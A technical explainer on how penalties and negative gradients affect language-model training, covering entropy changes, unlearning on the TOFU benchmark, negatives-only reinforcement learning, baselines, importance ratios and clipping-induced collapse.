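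| Penalised word | Probability | Type | log p penalty | Unlikelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.70 | Peak | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| sofa | 0.20 | Valley | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| floor | 0.07 | Valley | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| roof | 0.02 | Valley | −0.28 | −0.006 |
| moon | 0.01 | Valley | −0.26 | −0.003 |

Both penalties change entropy in the same direction, but when the target is "moon", the log p penalty lowers it about a hundred times as much as the other does. The log p penalty lowers entropy most when the target is "sofa", the most plausible alternative to "mat".

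The rule covers one small step, and repeated steps can reverse the result. When training penalises "mat" with the log p penalty at η = 1, entropy rises from 0.88 to 1.11 over the first two steps. It then falls to 0.37 by the fifth step, after "mat" has gone from likely to unlikely. Repeatedly penalising a likely token can therefore lead to the same overconfidence as penalising an unlikely one.

If a model trained on its own samples and every sampled token received the same penalty, the average first-order change in entropy would be zero. The model samples "mat" 70% of the time, and the entropy gained by penalizing it would exactly offset the entropy lost by penalizing the other four words. Entropy drifts in one direction only if training treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, for example because failed answers contain more unlikely tokens.

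### Training on one kind of token at a time

YSS and colleagues tested the rule by restricting which tokens could update a model. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 problems from the NuminaMath-LEAN mathematics collection. The model wrote eight answers per problem, and each answer scored 1 if its result and format were both correct and 0 otherwise. Each restricted run used only tokens with a particular advantage sign, a particular type (peak or valley), or both. For comparison, they also trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on all tokens.

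| Tokens used | Effect on entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage, peaks | Lowers it | Stable, but the reward soon levelled off |
| Positive advantage, valleys | Raises it | Rapid collapse into increasingly random text |
| Negative advantage, peaks | Raises it | Rapid collapse into increasingly random text |
| Negative advantage, valleys | Lowers it | Often an early improvement, then collapse into confident, repetitive or generic text |
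| All with positive advantage | Opposing effects | About as good as DAPO |
| All with negative advantage | Opposing effects | Fast learning, then collapse |
| All peaks | Opposing effects | Rapid collapse |
| All valleys | Opposing effects | More stable, but worse than DAPO or positive advantages only |

Entropy moved in the predicted direction in the first four runs, but it did not determine the outcome by itself. Of the two runs that lowered entropy, only the one with negative advantages collapsed. Collapse also does not require a negative gradient, since rewarding unlikely tokens in correct answers flattened the distribution and also ended in random text.

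The effects went in the same directions when the experiment was repeated with Qwen3-4B, and both entropy-raising runs again collapsed immediately. But penalising only valleys did not cause immediate collapse, and training on valleys of both signs matched DAPO. YSS and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B was less vulnerable because its entropy was lower. If so, results from one model may not show whether or when another would fail.

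The restrictions also make the effects stronger than in ordinary training, because updates on peaks and valleys partly offset each other and a run that keeps only one type loses that balance. The experiment therefore shows what each kind of update can do alone, but not how much it contributes when all of them act together. YSS and colleagues call penalties on peaks a plausible cause of the failures in the mixed runs, since both the run with all negative advantages and the run with all peaks included them.

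### Unlearning fictitious authors

Unlearning shows the effects of negative gradients more clearly, because some methods apply nothing else. A common test is TOFU, which contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, all written by GPT-4. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from this data. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Ideally, the model then behaves like one trained only on the remaining authors.

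Zhang and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-chat. They measured forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a model trained without data on the forgotten authors. They counted any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. A separate score, model utility, measured performance on the remaining authors and general knowledge.

When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. That 1% is two authors with 40 questions in total, and each step used 32, so the peak came within about five passes through the data. At 5% and 10%, its forget quality rose briefly, stayed below 0.05, and then fell to nearly zero. With NPO, forget quality plateaued instead. This fits the theorem about how fast the two methods drift.

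Zhang and colleagues note that a developer could stop gradient ascent early, but that the right stopping point varies from case to case without a clear pattern. Models trained past that point tended to write repeated words or gibberish.

Gradient ascent sometimes leaves a model's abilities mostly intact. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also tried to remove 1% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, and utility fell only from 0.624 to 0.599. But forget quality was 0.007, well below the usual threshold. Both results would be expected if the updates were too small in total to cause much damage or much forgetting.

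Li and colleagues made Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of the authors, then examined the answers it gave when it always chose its most likely token. When asked what the parents of an author called Takashi Nakamura did for a living, the original model answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. After gradient ascent, the model wrote "always" again and again.

NPO failed in a less obvious way, changing the wording of an answer without removing the fact. Another question was about which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer was that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

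### Why low scores hid both failures

Li and colleagues scored these answers with three standard TOFU measures, arranged so that lower values should mean better forgetting. Probability is the likelihood of the original answer. ROUGE-L measures how many words of the original answer appear in the new one in the same order. The Truth Ratio compares the probabilities of incorrect answers with that of a reworded correct answer.

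| Answer | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa, before unlearning | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa, after NPO | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Takashi Nakamura, after gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two measures test only whether the original wording is gone, not what replaced it. A string of "always" shares no words with the sentence about the mechanic and the florist, so it scores zero, the best possible result. The NPO answer shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the original, so the overlap is small even though "English" is the entire fact in question. The Truth Ratio did show a problem with NPO. At 0.34, it remained above half its original value, so the model still favoured a reworded correct answer over incorrect ones.

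A ROUGE-L score of zero is also the wrong target. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, a Llama-2-7B that had never seen the forgotten authors scored 0.41 on questions about them, because its fluent but wrong answers reused common phrases and words from the question. A score far below that level suggests that the model has lost more than the facts. The forget quality measure used by Zhang and colleagues compares the unlearned model with one that never had the information, so it can detect this loss, and it fell when gradient ascent went too far.

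Li and colleagues added a judge model that rated each answer for naturalness and for difference from the original. The naturalness rating identifies gibberish, and the difference rating identifies paraphrases. Even good scores on both would only show how the model answers ordinary questions. In their survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that benchmarks such as TOFU measure suppression well but cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. Attackers may still recover it with carefully designed prompts or a little retraining.

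### Does squeezing explain the repeated word?

Squeezing accounts fairly well for the paraphrases. Before unlearning, Li and colleagues collected many answers from the model and sorted them by probability. The judge rated the most likely answers as closest in meaning to the originals. When training began, these answers gained probability under both gradient ascent and NPO. Similarity alone would have lowered their probability along with that of the original answers, so the rise suggests that squeezing was initially the stronger effect. Under NPO the gain lasted, and the model's answers after training were nearly as close in meaning to the originals as the likely paraphrases were.

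Under gradient ascent, the likely answers later lost probability too. The same push fades under NPO, so gradient ascent's continued push must cause at least part of the later damage.

Squeezing could still be happening at that stage even though the likely answers become less likely, because a large fall in one token's probability can outweigh gains at all the others. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and squeezing raises the probability of 19 of them from 0.80 to 0.95. If the remaining token was not the top choice and its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes about eleven times less likely.

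The word "always" is harder to explain. In a single prediction, squeezing favours the token that was already the most likely alternative, and "always" is an unlikely first word for an answer about somebody's parents. Something must have raised its probability above that of thousands of tokens that started out more likely.

The constant push may move the model's hidden vectors in a similar direction in every context, which would raise the logits of the same tokens everywhere. Suppose "always" starts 12 logits behind the best candidate and gains 0.1 on it per step. It would catch up after 120 steps and be about 160,000 times as likely as that candidate after 240. The model would then write "always" after almost any text, including another "always". With a fading push, the same shift would slow down and might never close the gap. A shared shift would explain why the repeated word has nothing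 to do with the question, but this is a conjecture that the measurements by Li and colleagues do not test.

Based on their DPO experiments, Ren and Sutherland conjecture instead that a model generates repeated phrases more easily as it becomes more confident in its top tokens. They measured this rise in confidence on existing answers, not on text the model was generating itself. The work on self-reinforcement makes it plausible that higher confidence leads to repetition, because likely sentences repeat more readily, but it does not show that squeezing started the loops in models trained with negative gradients.

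If a shared shift is the cause, "always" should already have a high probability at the start of an answer. If self-reinforcement is the main cause, its probability should start lower and climb with each copy. Researchers could test these conjectures with the method of Xu and colleagues, by placing zero, one, two or more copies of the word in a collapsed model's context and measuring the probability of another.

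## Why penalising a model's own wrong answers can improve it

A model can improve when it is trained only on penalties for its wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) discarded every correct answer during reinforcement learning and penalised only the wrong ones. Both of their models got better at mathematics and performed almost as well as with GRPO. The negatives-only run by YSS and colleagues also learned fast before it collapsed, so any explanation has to account for both outcomes.

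### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. The training set was 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked the final results. One run learned only from wrong answers, giving every token in them a score of −1, and another learned only from right answers, giving every token +1. They compared these runs with GRPO and PPO (an older reinforcement learning method), which both learn from right and wrong answers.

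They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally. A model that solves every problem half the time has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@256 of almost 100%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

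To estimate Pass@k for one problem, the researchers sample n answers, count the c right ones and compute

1 − [ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers] / [ways to choose k of all n answers]

With one right answer out of four, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so Pass@2 is 0.5.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent. AIME 2025 is a harder competition that was not in the training data.

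| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards scaled by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalising wrong answers alone raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, and left Pass@256 unchanged. Training on right answers alone raised Pass@1 nearly as much but lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points, so the model could no longer solve, in 256 attempts, some problems that it had solved before training. The AIME differences at Pass@256 are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems. The scores correspond to 14 solved before training, 16 after penalising wrong answers, 15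 after GRPO and 13 after training on right answers.

The last row shows Zhu and colleagues' Weighted-REINFORCE variant, which gives right answers a reward of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. It matched or beat GRPO at every k they report for MATH and AIME 2025.

The difference between training on wrong answers and training on right answers is larger for Qwen3-4B. Training on wrong answers raised its Pass@1 on MATH in non-thinking mode to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO and close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Training on right answers alone did not improve the model.

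Entropy on held-out problems followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly in the right-answers run, stayed near its starting level in the wrong-answers run, and declined gradually under GRPO and PPO. All the runs included a small bonus for high entropy, so the penalties may not be the only reason entropy stayed high in the wrong-answers run. But the bonus did not prevent the drop in the right-answers run.

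Other researchers have also found that standard reinforcement learning reduces variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models during GRPO training with their starting versions, using the same number of samples for each. The trained models eventually solved fewer of the training problems. They also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had not yet solved. Song and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety that spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones.

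### Why the average penalty has a minimum

A penalty on log p has no minimum, but sampling from the current model changes what the penalties add up to. Let P(wrong) be the total probability of all wrong answers to a problem. The model produces each wrong answer y with probability p(y), and the program then applies the gradient of log p(y), written ∇log p(y). The average gradient is

[sum of p(y) · ∇log p(y) over all wrong answers y]

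= [sum of ∇p(y) over all wrong answers y]

= ∇P(wrong)

The second line follows because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y) divided by p(y), and the model produces each answer y with probability p(y), which cancels the division. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of a wrong answer, which cannot fall below zero.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues give the same reason in words in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025): an answer that has become unlikely rarely appears in fresh samples. The cancellation fails for a fixed set of old answers because the program keeps penalising them after the model stops producing them.

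The same reasoning shows what happens to individual tokens. Let w(i) be the chance that an answer ends up wrong if token i comes next, and let w̄ be the average of these chances, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the logits can change freely, the average change in the logit of token i is

−η · p(i) · ( w(i) − w̄ )

Suppose "The cat sat on the" is part of a longer answer that is wrong half the time when the next word is "mat" and a quarter of the time when it is any other word. Then w̄ is 0.425. On average, the logit of "mat" falls by 0.053η, the logit of "sofa" rises by 0.035η, and the logits of the other three words rise by smaller amounts.

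If every word leads to failure equally often, the average change is zero, which protects the harmless parts of wrong answers. When a comma appears in a failed solution, the program penalises it, but in other samples it penalises the comma's alternatives in proportion to how often the model writes them. A fixed collection of failed solutions lacks this balance because it contains the same comma every time.

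### Rewards and penalties have the same average effect

Since every answer is either right or wrong, lowering P(wrong) raises P(right) by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues' two objectives, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, therefore differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. This explains why penalties alone can improve a model, but not why they preserved variety better than rewards alone.

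In reinforcement learning terms, the two runs differ only in their baseline, a number subtracted from every score. Training on right answers scores them 1 and wrong answers 0. Subtracting 1 gives 0 and −1, the scores for training on wrong answers. The variant with +0.1 and −1 corresponds to subtracting about 0.91 and then multiplying by 1.1. Le Roux and colleagues note that a baseline does not change the average gradient when the samples come from the current model.

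However, a real training step uses a limited number of samples, and the baseline determines the effect of each one. Suppose a problem has two right answers, A and B, each with probability 0.3, and one wrong answer, C, with probability 0.4. The table shows the effect of a single sampled answer, using log p and η = 1.

| Answer | Start | After rewarding A | After penalising C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
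| B (right) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Rewarding A and penalising C both make the wrong answer, C, less likely, but rewarding A also takes probability from B. The model is then more likely to sample A again, and another reward would widen the gap between A and B. Penalising C leaves A and B equally likely. If the program averaged over very many samples before each step, A and B would receive equal rewards, so rewarding correct answers would no longer favour A over B.

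Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrated this effect years before the experiments on language models. In their opening example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy strongly favours the worst. They compared two baselines that gave the same average gradient and equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, which makes more updates positive, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, though learning can be slower. Most of their theory covers a different type of gradient step from the one used for language models, but they report similar behaviour with the ordinary type.

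Sampling noise could thus plausibly explain the difference in variety, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Their runs also differed from the ideal case in other ways, such as taking several steps on each batch and clipping the updates.

Even the average update reduces variety among right answers, because those that were already more likely gain more. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point. They add that wrong answers show the opposite pattern, because the most likely errors receive the strongest penalties. Penalising wrong answers avoids the extra concentration that comes from rewarding whichever right answer happened to be sampled, but it does not treat all right answers equally.

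### The explanation given by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues analyse the gradient of p instead of log p. This is the linear penalty from the table of weights, and it pushes the sampled token's logit in proportion to p(1 − p). Their training code instead uses the token's probability divided by its probability at sampling as the loss. Just after sampling, the gradient of that ratio equals the gradient of log p, so the push is proportional to 1 − p. *AGPO* (2026), which uses Weighted-REINFORCE as a comparison, writes its objective with log p.

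The difference matters for rare tokens. Under their formula, a sampled token with a probability of 0.001 receives a push of 0.001, but in training it receives 0.999. The model samples such a token only once in a thousand times, so the average push is still 0.001. But when the model does sample it, the large push lands on a token far below the peaks of the distribution, where squeezing does the most harm.

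Zhu and colleagues draw three conclusions from their formula. One is that penalties spare tokens the model is confident about, such as ordinary grammar. This is true under either formula, because both contain the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, the push in training is only 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that a penalty shifts probability to other candidates according to the probabilities the model already assigns them, which encourages the model to try alternatives. But their formula describes logits, and a token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. The conclusion is correct when the penalised token is a peak, and YSS and colleagues found that most sampled tokens were peaks. Zhu and colleagues do not report how likely their penalised tokens were.

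Their remaining argument is that penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes, which prevents it from overtraining on problems it has mastered. This is true for a problem the model always solves. On a problem it always fails, penalties never stop, even though they carry no information about which token to prefer. Every w(i) is then 1, so the average update is zero, but each sampled answer still changes the weights.

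### When penalties alone stop working

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained for hundreds of steps only by penalising wrong answers, but not when they used Weighted-REINFORCE. They suggest that long runs may need some reward for right answers, and that penalties alone might serve as a warm-up before standard reinforcement learning. They caution that they mainly studied Qwen models, which are strong at reasoning, and only tasks with a clear right or wrong result.

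Such a decline can still happen with a bounded objective, because the bound applies to the average update, not to each noisy step. Penalties on likely tokens can spread small amounts of probability over thousands of senseless ones, and training penalises a senseless token only after the model writes it. A small reward for right answers counteracts this by directly raising the probability of text that leads to them.

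The starting model matters too. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models for 300 steps each, with a different set of mathematics problems:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with wrong answers alone, though training on both kinds worked better.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with wrong answers alone and eventually wrote garbled text.
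- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, got worse.

Training on right answers alone also failed on the last two models. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess results without working through the problem, and the distilled model again got worse. All three models improved when training used both right and wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best setting tested gave rewards half the weight of penalties, compared with a tenth in Weighted-REINFORCE.

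Older samples may partly explain these failures. The reported batch sizes imply about 16 steps per round of sampling for Tang and colleagues and about four for Zhu and colleagues. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under the conditions in which the other two models failed, so the age of the samples cannot fully explain the failures.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested other tasks with about two steps per round. They trained models for 300 steps on either mathematics or SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent.

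| Model and test | Before training | Right and wrong answers | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers works only if the model is already proficient at the task, as measured by Pass@k. The SynLogic results fit this well, but the Llama results on mathematics do not. Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet penalising wrong answers alone produced most of the gain from full training. A simpler reading of these four cases is that the model must already succeed reasonably often. Before training, Llama solved about a third of the mathematics problems but fewer than one in a hundred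 logic puzzles.

A small example shows why rewards help more than penalties when right answers are rare. Suppose a model chooses among 100 equally likely answers, of which one is right. Rewarding the right answer once raises its log-probability by about 0.99η, while penalising one wrong answer raises it by only 0.01η. Rewards and penalties still contribute equally on average, because the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one. But the method used by Wu and colleagues compares answers within a group, so a group of only wrong answers produces no update. With eight answers per group, about 92% of the groups in this example are discarded for this reason. This removes most of the penalties but none of the rewards.

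Zhu and colleagues keep those groups and give every wrong answer a fixed score of −1. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that this fixed penalty easily leads to collapse, and that a larger penalty relative to the reward makes training less stable. It also cites earlier experiments in which performance fell severely when training kept groups of only wrong answers without normalising their scores. This fits the analysis of problems that a model always fails, where penalties add noise but no useful average direction.

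Another result from Wu and colleagues raises doubts about how much Qwen models learn from their mistakes. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH500, a gain 60% as large as the one from training on wrong answers. Much of the gain from wrong answers may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had, whichever answers the program penalises. Random rewards lowered Llama's score from 32.5% to 26.8%, so its smaller gain from wrong answers is better evidence that the penalties carried useful information. Zhu and colleagues do not compare their results with random penalties.

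The kind of mistake may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write wrong solutions with coherent reasoning and used them as negative examples. This outperformed all the compared methods across three models and seven benchmarks, whereas simpler ways of using wrong answers often did worse than the reinforcement learning baseline. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, found that penalising nearly correct answers held back the correct answers most. Plausible mistakes may teach finer distinctions but also share more valid steps with correct solutions, so their value probably depends on how precisely a method separates the error from the valid steps.

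### Earlier evidence from preference training

The idea that fresh samples and negative gradients work well together predates these experiments. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the two separately and together in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. To test negative gradients, they compared DPO with ordinary training on the preferred answers alone, using the same fixed data. DPO raised a reward model's scores more for both a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral-7B.

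They then used artificial tasks, in which the reward depended only on an answer's length, to test when the penalty matters. When the best answers were much shorter than those the model usually wrote, DPO clearly outperformed training on preferred answers alone. Applying DPO to new answers sampled from the current model worked even better in this case, and also outperformed PPO. When the best length was already typical of the model, DPO and training on preferred answers alone performed about equally well.

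Tajwar and colleagues noticed that the probability removed from rejected answers goes disproportionately to outputs that were already most likely, and does not always reach the preferred answer. In the Pythia experiment, both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely, while in the Mistral experiment the preferred answer became more likely. They attribute the difference to Mistral's greater capacity and to training pairs whose answers were less alike.

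Their finding that negative gradients help most when good answers are unlikely is compatible with the failures on SynLogic, because DPO always pairs the rejected answer with a preferred one, which shows where some of the probability should go. With penalties alone, the model's existing preferences determine where the probability goes, and they help only if they already include good answers.

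## How reinforcement learning on failed attempts collapses

The average penalty on a model's own wrong answers has a minimum only if the answers are sampled from the current model. Developers often keep training on a stored batch while the model changes, and an answer stays in that batch no matter how unlikely the model becomes to produce it.

Suppose an older version of the model gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.2 and the current version gives it 0.001. The answer makes up a fifth of the stored samples but would make up a thousandth of fresh ones, so training penalises it 200 times as often as it should. The average penalty is then a weighted sum of log p, which has no minimum.

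### Stale answers without a correction

Le Roux and colleagues tested this case with REINFORCE, the basic method that multiplies the gradient of an answer's log p by the answer's score. They sampled 16 answers from Llama 3 8B for each training question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Right answers scored +1 and wrong ones −1, and the model made one pass through the data. Accuracy rose and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs lacked the phrase "The answer is", which marked a finished solution.

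Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how strong the penalties can be before this happens. They subtract a baseline V from every score r, so that training penalises answers scoring below V. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y under the older model and r̄ that model's average score. If the logits can change freely, the average change in the logit of y is

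η · [ μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − (r̄ − V) · p(y) ]

The first term stays constant during training because it depends only on the older model. When V is below r̄, the second term pushes an answer's logit down, and pushes harder as the answer becomes more likely. At V = r̄ the second term is zero, and every logit keeps moving at a constant rate indefinitely. When V is above r̄, the second term changes sign and further raises the logits of answers that are already likely.

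For example, take two right answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25 under the older model, and a wrong answer, C, with 0.40. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.6. The formula of Arnal and colleagues for the end of training gives these probabilities:

| Baseline V | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rewards only) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
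| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 (average score) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline equals the average score, training eliminates a right answer only because the older model sampled it less often than another. In a simulation with 100 options, Arnal and colleagues found that once the baseline reached the average score, the policy settled on a single option that was not the best, and further rounds of sampling and training did not recover the others.

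GRPO uses each group's average score as its baseline, which is exactly the critical value. Arnal and colleagues tested that baseline on language models without an importance ratio or clipping, refreshing the samples every 250 steps. All seven runs of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems collapsed. Another seven runs with the baseline 0.1 lower (scores were +1 or −1) trained stably. Raising the baseline above the average made training collapse sooner. Entropy fell in the collapsing runs, as the theory predicts.

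The theory alone does not explain the fall in accuracy, since a model that always gives the same right answer would still score well. Arnal and colleagues argue that a language model needs variety to handle many different problems. The constant push on the logits may also do damage of its own, as it does in gradient ascent.

Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ to every score, which amounts to extra supervised training on the older model's answers, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both describe the method this way. This extra training keeps the model close to its older version, which has a drawback. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a lowered baseline averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO, but did worse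 than GRPO on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

### What the importance ratio and clipping do to the push

Multiplying each update by the importance ratio, p/μ, corrects the mistake. In the opening example the ratio is 0.001/0.2, or 0.005, which cancels the factor of 200. Multiplying the gradient of log p by p/μ gives the gradient of p divided by μ, so the ratio turns a log p penalty into the linear penalty, which has a minimum at p = 0.

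The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can become extreme. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer's ratio is about 145. Le Roux and colleagues found that such ratios made gradients grow as the model moved away from its samples. When they used a dataset with 60% wrong answers and loosened the usual limit on gradient size, 31% of the trained model's solutions were malformed, up from 12% before training. Under the same conditions, capping the ratio at 1 for wrong answers kept training stable enough to improve the model.

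They also proved that if the ratio has any positive minimum for penalised answers, the objective again has no bound.

With this correction, penalties can safely outweigh rewards. When scores are +1 and −1, rewards and penalties have equal total weight at the critical baseline of Arnal and colleagues, who trained without a ratio and needed more weight on rewards. Le Roux and colleagues used a ratio and got their best accuracy when rewards carried only 10% to 20% of the weight. The two results are compatible because the ratio reduces the weight of a penalised answer as it becomes unlikely, which doesn't happen without the ratio.

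GRPO calculates a ratio for each token and clips it. The table shows how several rules scale the gradient of log p for a penalised token.

| Rule | Ratio 0.01 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio without clipping | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| GRPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Ratio capped at 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio kept at 1 or above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

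GRPO's clipping does not cap how strongly a penalty pushes down a token that has become more likely, but comparing every answer with the same older model helps keep rewards and penalties in balance. *ASymPO* (2026) explains that the advantages in a group add up to zero, but without that comparison the size of each answer's contribution depends on its current log-probability. Penalised answers that have become unlikely can then outweigh the rewarded ones.

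### Where clipping fails

Clipping can discard most of the training signal when samples are very old. In the experiment by Le Roux and colleagues, PPO, which uses the same clipping as GRPO, made little progress because most answers soon moved outside the permitted range.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested a more extreme case. GRPO commonly takes about four steps on each batch of answers, but they took 1,024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each step used a different part of the batch, so training on similar answers could make an answer unlikely before it was first used. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training discarded a growing share of tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed midway through the run.

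Tighter clipping does not always make training more stable either. YSS and colleagues compared two clipping thresholds for penalised tokens when training SmolLM3-3B to answer questions that require several searches. The run with the tighter threshold collapsed without a fall in entropy. Tighter clipping also did not improve stability in runs with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

They attribute this to the kind of token that clipping removes. A token whose probability falls from 0.02 to 0.01 has a ratio of 0.5, while one that falls from 0.90 to 0.89 has a ratio of about 0.99. Both fall by 0.01, but clipping removes only the unlikely token from training. Tight clipping can therefore leave mainly the penalties on likely tokens, which usually flatten the distribution.

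### The tokens after an unlikely one

Tian and colleagues first tracked the ratios of penalised tokens to find out what caused the collapse under loose clipping. Their average stayed near 1 in stable runs and dropped sharply before a collapse. The researchers then marked every penalised token with a ratio below a very small threshold, such as 0.0001, as a trigger, and repeated the training, leaving out different parts of the wrong answers.

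| Tokens left out of wrong answers | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| The triggers only | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| Every answer that contains a trigger | Stable |

The triggers were therefore not the main cause, since their tiny ratios already reduce the push on them to almost nothing. The tokens that follow can have ordinary ratios, because each ratio is calculated given all the tokens before it.

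Suppose the 20th token of a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.0001 and the 21st has a ratio of 0.9. GRPO penalises the 21st with a weight of 0.9. But if the first 19 tokens are as likely as before, the current model is 10,000 times less likely than the older one to reach the 21st token. A full correction would multiply the ratios and give a weight of 0.00009.

GRPO therefore keeps penalising tokens in contexts that the current model almost never produces. Fresh samples would rarely include those contexts, so later batches would not correct errors there, and the damage can spread to other contexts through shared weights.

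The model collapsed here even though its loss has a minimum. With clipping from 0 to 5, the penalty on each token of a wrong answer is its ratio times a constant, which cannot fall below zero. The minimum is at zero probability for every sampled token, including correct words and punctuation, so training can harm the model before reaching it.

The comparison is imperfect because the text after a trigger usually contains many more tokens than the triggers do, so part of the benefit may come from removing more of the penalty.

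### Removing the limits one at a time

In *DISPO*, Karaman, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the ratio stops adjusting the penalties in one direction. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with a method that multiplies each token's update by its ratio. In the full version, the ratio for tokens in wrong answers could range from 0 to 101.

In one test they did not let that ratio fall below 1, as in the last row of the table of rules, so tokens that were already unlikely received the full push. Accuracy fell quickly, and answer length dropped towards zero. The proof by Le Roux and colleagues predicts this failure for a ratio with a positive minimum, although the proof does not cover length. Answers may have shortened because penalties throughout an answer raised the probability of the marker that ends it, but the experiment did not track which tokens gained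 probability.

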